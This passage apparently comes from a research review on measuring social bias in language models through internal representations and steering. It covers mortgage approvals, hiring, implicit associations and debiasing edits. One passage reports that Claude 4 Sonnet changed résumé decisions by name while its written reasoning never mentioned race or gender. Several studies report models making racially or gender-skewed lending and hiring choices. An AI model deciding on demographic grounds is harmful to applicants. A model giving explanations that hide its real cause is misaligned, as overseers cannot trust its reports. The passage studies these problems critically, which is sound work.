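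Jeliński and colleagues also measured the internal shift and the output in the same fine-tuned model. These measurements could help a developer check a model after training, but they don't show that associations in a pretrained model predict what a classifier will do later. They also leave open whether the link is causal.

### Is a concept one straight direction?

BiasLens and most related methods assume that one direction can represent a concept wherever it appears. This can fail if, for example, a model represents everyday mentions of Muslims at (2, 0), mentions in news about attacks at (0, 2), and unrelated text at (0, 0). The direction (1, 1) separates both kinds of mention from the unrelated text. If negative sentiment points along (0, 1), its cosine is 0.71 with that direction, but 0 with the everyday mentions and 1 with the news mentions. The single direction detects mentions of the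 group perfectly but misrepresents how the model treats an ordinary comment.

Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, found that directions for social groups often fail outside the data used to find them. A gender direction learned from biographies identified gender in other biographies with an F1 score of 0.91, but directions learned from other collections scored only 0.45 on the same biographies. On Jigsaw's comments, using directions from other collections lowered the score for identity groups from 0.38 to 0.23. Gender and religion were easier to detect than race and disability. Some of these failures may occur because the collections define and label groups differently.

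This is a reason for caution about BiasLens. Its classifiers separated concept sentences from random ones with an average accuracy above 99%, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the directions are meaningful. However, GPT-4o wrote all the concept sentences as short descriptions, while the random sentences all came from the web. A classifier could be very accurate just by recognising GPT-4o's style, and steering would then add that style along with the concept.

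In a follow-up, *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) tested whether straight directions were the problem. They trained linear classifiers, and classifiers with an extra layer that let them learn curved boundaries, to detect identity groups from the vectors of pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and Llama. Across eight collections of text, the linear classifiers did about as well as the others, with a tiny advantage (an effect size of 0.08, where 0.2 counts as small).

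Jigsaw's comments were among the exceptions. The curved boundaries worked better on them, with an effect size of 0.47, and stayed better when the researchers tested the same classifiers on other collections. For RoBERTa, the average score rose from 0.40 to about 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Jigsaw was the largest collection, with at least ten times as many examples as two of the others, so the smaller collections may not have had enough data to reveal a curve. A straight direction is a sensible default, but it seems to lose some information on the kind of text that toxicity filters handle.

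As with TCAV, detecting a group doesn't prove that the model uses that information. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) goes further for gender by finding a direction without labelled data and using it to steer a model's predictions. BiasLens also uses steering, but only to build its concept vectors. A further experiment could test whether the model relies on a link between a topic and negative sentiment by weakening that link and having the model classify the same reviews again.

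## Equal mortgage decisions with unequal internal representations

A model can treat two groups equally while representing them differently inside. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested this with mortgage applications. The decoder model Gemma 3 approved applicants with typically Black and typically white names equally often, but when the researchers exaggerated the internal difference between the groups, it reversed nearly all its approvals for one of them. They argue that auditors can't judge a model's fairness from its outputs alone. Their experiment shows that the internal difference can affect decisions, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Studies of models whose decisions do differ by race give better reasons to examine internal representations.

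### Applications that differ only in a name

Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair gave the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). One had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans, drawn from lists of 15 names each. The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is instruction-tuned and has 48 layers. The researchers blocked every output token except A for approve and B for deny.

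Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved the application with the white name in 12 of these and the one with the Black name in 10, a split that chance would easily produce (p = 0.83). Its confidence, the raw score for A minus the raw score for B, did not differ significantly by race either.

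With this many pairs, an overall gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points is unlikely. The gap could still be larger among borderline applicants, since someone with a very low credit score would be rejected under any name. The researchers found no significant gap in any band of credit scores, but each of the 20 bands has only about 75 pairs, which makes a gap harder to detect. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups equally.

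### How the internal difference grows

Each layer of the network turns every token into a new vector. Tripathy and Buckmann used the vector h for the last token of the application, where the model is about to answer and can draw on everything before it. At each layer they calculated

difference vector = average over all pairs of (h for the Black name − h for the white name)

This is the simplest kind of concept direction, one group's average vector minus the other's. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual names and keeps what differs between the two lists.

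In Gemma, the length of this vector rose from zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies information about race and suppresses it just before answering.

The difference grew from layer 24 to its peak at layer 46, mostly because all the vectors grew. At both layers, it was only about 1% of the size of the applications' vectors. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found exceptionally large internal values in Gemma 3 models.

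The fall in the last layer may also reflect a change of scale. Gemma rescales its vectors just before producing an answer, and the software library used in the study normally returns the last vector after that step. The cosine similarity between paired applications was close to 1 throughout but dipped slightly in the last layer, whereas it should have risen if the model were erasing the difference there.

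Some internal difference is inevitable when a model reads different names, so the researchers also tested whether it could change decisions.

### Reversing decisions by steering

The researchers steered Gemma by adding the difference vector to its internal state or subtracting it:

new h = h ± strength × difference vector

where a plus sign pushes an application towards the Black names and a minus sign towards the white names. The strength went up to 40, or forty times the average difference between the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann applied the push at one layer at a time to 100 pairs and counted the reversed decisions. The last column of the table shows what should happen if the vector simply makes approval less likely when added and more likely when subtracted.

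| Original decision | Push towards | Decisions reversed in Gemma | Expected reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 white names, approved | Black names | Nearly all, at strength 40 in layers 18–24 | Yes |
| 31 Black names, approved | White names | Few | No |
| 68 white names, denied | Black names | Few | No |
| 69 Black names, denied | White names | Few | Yes |

The researchers call this pattern a highly asymmetric bias. They expected similar rates in the first two rows if the model treated race symmetrically. But if a push towards Black names makes approval less likely, the opposite push should make approval more likely and so shouldn't turn approvals into denials. Only the last row differs from what a simple bias against Black applicants would produce.

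Even that row may have an explanation unrelated to race. Gemma denied more than two thirds of the applicants, some with very low credit scores, so many denials may have been further from the borderline than the approvals. Comparing approvals and denials of equal confidence would show whether the asymmetry is real.

Qwen showed the opposite asymmetry. Steering mainly reversed decisions about applicants with Black names, and it worked in later layers. Qwen would have the same bias as Gemma if steering these applicants towards white names turned denials into approvals, and the opposite bias if it turned approvals into denials.

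Steering mostly stopped Llama from reliably answering the question. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below 0.5. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama's smaller size is responsible, and they don't count the result as evidence that Llama resists steering.

### Vectors from later layers and other names

Steering had little effect in Gemma's late layers, even though the difference vector was longest there. To test whether the late vectors were noise, the researchers added them at layer 24, where the model was sensitive to steering. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10, and the vectors from layers 44 and 46 both worked better than the one from layer 24.

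They conclude that the late layers carry a stronger signal about race. However, they matched the multipliers but not the lengths of the vectors. A late-layer vector has a length of 1,200, so multiplying it by 10 gives 12,000. If the layer 24 vector had a length of 200, multiplying it by 40 would give only 8,000, and the late vector would make a larger change with a quarter of the multiplier. The result suggests that the late vectors aren't random, but not that their direction has a stronger effect.

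The placebo test has a similar weakness. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the difference vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. But they would be shorter anyway, because the average difference between two random samples from one list tends towards zero. A fair comparison would scale the placebo vectors to the length of the originals.

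The placebo also can't show that the original vector represents race. The vector may represent any other difference between the two lists of names, such as social class, age or how common the names are. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examines one such property, whether a model's vocabulary stores a name whole or splits it into pieces. This difference affected internal representations within all eight racial and gender groups studied, and steering along the corresponding directions changed the models' later choices. If the Black names in the mortgage study were split more often than the white ones, the difference vector would include that too, and comparisons within one race would largely average it out.

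Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to look for features representing race at four layers of Gemma. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two groups, after adjusting for credit score, income and the other financial details. None of the top features was recognisably connected with race, whereas Simbeck and Mahran had found features shared by Islam and violence in other models. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that race is spread over many features or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. It's also possible that the difference vector doesn't mainly represent race.

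### What a strong push can show

A critic could object that a change forty times the natural difference shows what a model could do, not what it does with real applications. The natural difference is 1% of the size of an application's vector, so multiplying it by 40 brings it to about 40% of that size. No real name would change the model's internal state that much.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including ones based on average differences, push a network's vectors outside their natural range. Sometimes this is harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive and produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

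For example, suppose a model approves applicants with a positive score, and

score = 3 − 0.5 × (the amount by which x exceeds 10, if it does)

where x measures how typically Black a name is. If real names have values of x between 0 and 1, every name gets a score of 3 and names never affect the decision. Adding 40 to x lowers the score to about −12, so the model denies the loan. The steering experiment would find a strong bias that no real applicant would ever encounter.

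The mortgage data give some reason to suspect this. Suppose Gemma approves an application with a confidence of 4, and a push of strength 40 is just enough to reverse the decision. If the effect were proportional, the natural difference, which has strength 1, would lower confidence by 0.1. The study found no significant gap in confidence, so the effect may be much weaker at natural strength, or something else about the names may offset it. Grant and colleagues stress that an unnatural internal state doesn't by itself make a conclusion wrong. But according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

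### Models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also present evidence that fair answers can hide biased associations, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, which it passed. On one test, it correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying that there was not enough information.

They then tested eight models with prompts that ask the model to write one of two group labels or names next to each word in a list. The bias score is

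bias = share of group 1's words that fit its stereotype + share of group 2's words that fit its stereotype − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", including five in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", including five in science and mathematics. The bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

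On average, the models showed biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, the exceptions being Asian and Hispanic names. They also made biased choices in 19 of the 21 corresponding decision tasks, such as recommending a white candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. The exceptions there were Buddhism and body weight. The biases in decisions were weaker, and not all were unfavourable, since the models tended to favour gay people.

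Bai and colleagues measured associations only from what the models wrote, so their results support better tests of outputs at least as much as they support examining internal representations. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it compared two. The mortgage study also used separate judgements, so asking Gemma to choose which of two similar applicants should get a loan might have revealed a bias that its separate approvals did not.

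The earlier version also reports that the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high with the maximum association as with none. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second. The association score predicted decisions better than a score based on embeddings did, though the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, not from GPT-4.

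Two studies suggest that the pattern extends to other groups but depends on how the model answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in the models' answers to direct questions, but in word lists the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces some of these associations.

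### When a model doesn't notice race

The words "black" and "white" are also colours, which complicates the results. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This training reduced the model's agreement with stereotypes about Black people from 49.6% to 8.1% when it was asked directly. In word-association tasks, however, the training raised the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the tasks used names typical of Black and white people instead of the colour words, the trained model's share was only 38.5%.

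Sun and colleagues examined the internal representations of a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, and found that the trained model mostly treated the two words as colours. They argue that its safeguards stay inactive when it fails to recognise race. When they inserted the model's own vectors for the racial meaning of the words, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Some of the original answers may have described the colour of objects rather than people, since revolvers are often black.

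Here the model became less biased when its internal signal about race was stronger, so a weaker signal isn't always safer. An auditor who rated models higher for smaller internal differences might have preferred the version that gave more biased answers.

### Decisions that do differ by race

Internal methods are more informative when a model's decisions already differ, because researchers can check whether removing a signal closes the gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five models what interest rate to offer 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When given each applicant's race and full financial details, all five offered Black applicants higher rates on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

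One of the five models was the same version of Llama 3.1 8B that approved applicants with Black and white names equally often in the mortgage study. Its interest rate gap here was 5 basis points. The two results are compatible because Cook and Kazinnik stated race directly, and interest rates can show differences too small to change an approval decision. Rates and approvals can even differ in opposite directions. When another model, Mistral, was given only race and credit score, it set higher rates for Black men with low scores but was also more confident about approving them.

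Prompts can change the outcome too. Public Citizen's *study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarizes an experiment in which telling models to be unbiased eliminated the racial gap in recommended approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

Cook and Kazinnik computed a direction for race from pairs of sentences that differed only in "Black" or "white", then used it to steer the models. This reduced the average gap by about a third, and by about 70% at best. But they chose the steering strength that worked best on the same applications, and the options included a strength of zero, so the method could hardly make the gap worse. They also steered only one group's applications to match the other's, which a bank could do only by treating applicants differently by race.

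The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks is a better test. They gave models real résumés with Black or white and male or female names, and told the models not to discriminate. The models were nearly unbiased when the prompts were simple. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

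To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in a separate set of invented scenarios. They then moved every internal vector to the midpoint between the groups:

new v = v − (position of v along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If Black names average 6 along the race direction and white names average 4, every vector's value along that direction is set to 5. On average, this shifts each group by half the natural difference, whereas the shifts in the mortgage study were up to forty times that difference. This intervention reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points. It also worked when the résumés signalled race only through membership of a college alumni network, so the direction must capture more than the spelling of names.

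This is good evidence that the models were using the internal signal in their decisions, though the edit had side effects. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the mortgage study, fell from 73.2% to 69.5% on a general knowledge test.

Strong steering can be misleading. In the mortgage study, steering Gemma towards Black names led to denials, which suggests a hidden bias against Black applicants. In realistic hiring prompts, however, Gemma favoured Black candidates. Both results may be right because the tasks differ, but the steering result did not predict which group Gemma would favour in hiring.

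### What an internal audit could add

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require testing both a model's decisions and whether steering with demographic differences changes them. They also found that someone could deliberately make Gemma's decisions unequal again, so passing an output test doesn't guarantee that a model will stay fair.

The argument is reasonable, but researchers found most of the gaps described here through better tests of outputs. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, Cook and Kazinnik asked for interest rates, and Bai and colleagues compared people directly. An auditor could use all three methods without access to a model's weights, which the companies behind many leading models don't release.

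Studying a model's internal representations is most useful for finding the cause of a disparity already observed in its outputs. The model's written explanation doesn't always reveal that cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

Internal tests can also fail when the prompt changes. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found a part of Gemma 2B's internal space that encoded race in university applications. Replacing each applicant's values there with the average across races reduced a measure of bias from 13.5 to 5.8. When they presented the same information as a bulleted list, the measure fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the model now rejected almost everyone, with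 its acceptance rate dropping from 41% to about 4%. An auditor who checked only the bias measure would have missed this failure.

None of this shows whether associations from pretraining predict a classifier's bias. Bias often carries over when developers prompt a model, but in the mortgage study the model had a measurable internal difference and no gap in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't compare Gemma's decisions before and after instruction tuning because the untuned version approved every application, so they can't show that tuning suppressed an earlier bias.

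A more useful audit would move the vectors to the midpoint, as Karvonen and Marks did, and check whether the decisions change. In the mortgage study, this would show whether the internal difference caused any of the 22 unequal decisions. Researchers could then repeat the test on dozens of models to see whether those that respond most to the edit in simple prompts also show the largest gaps in realistic ones. If they do, the internal measure would help predict gaps that simple output tests miss.
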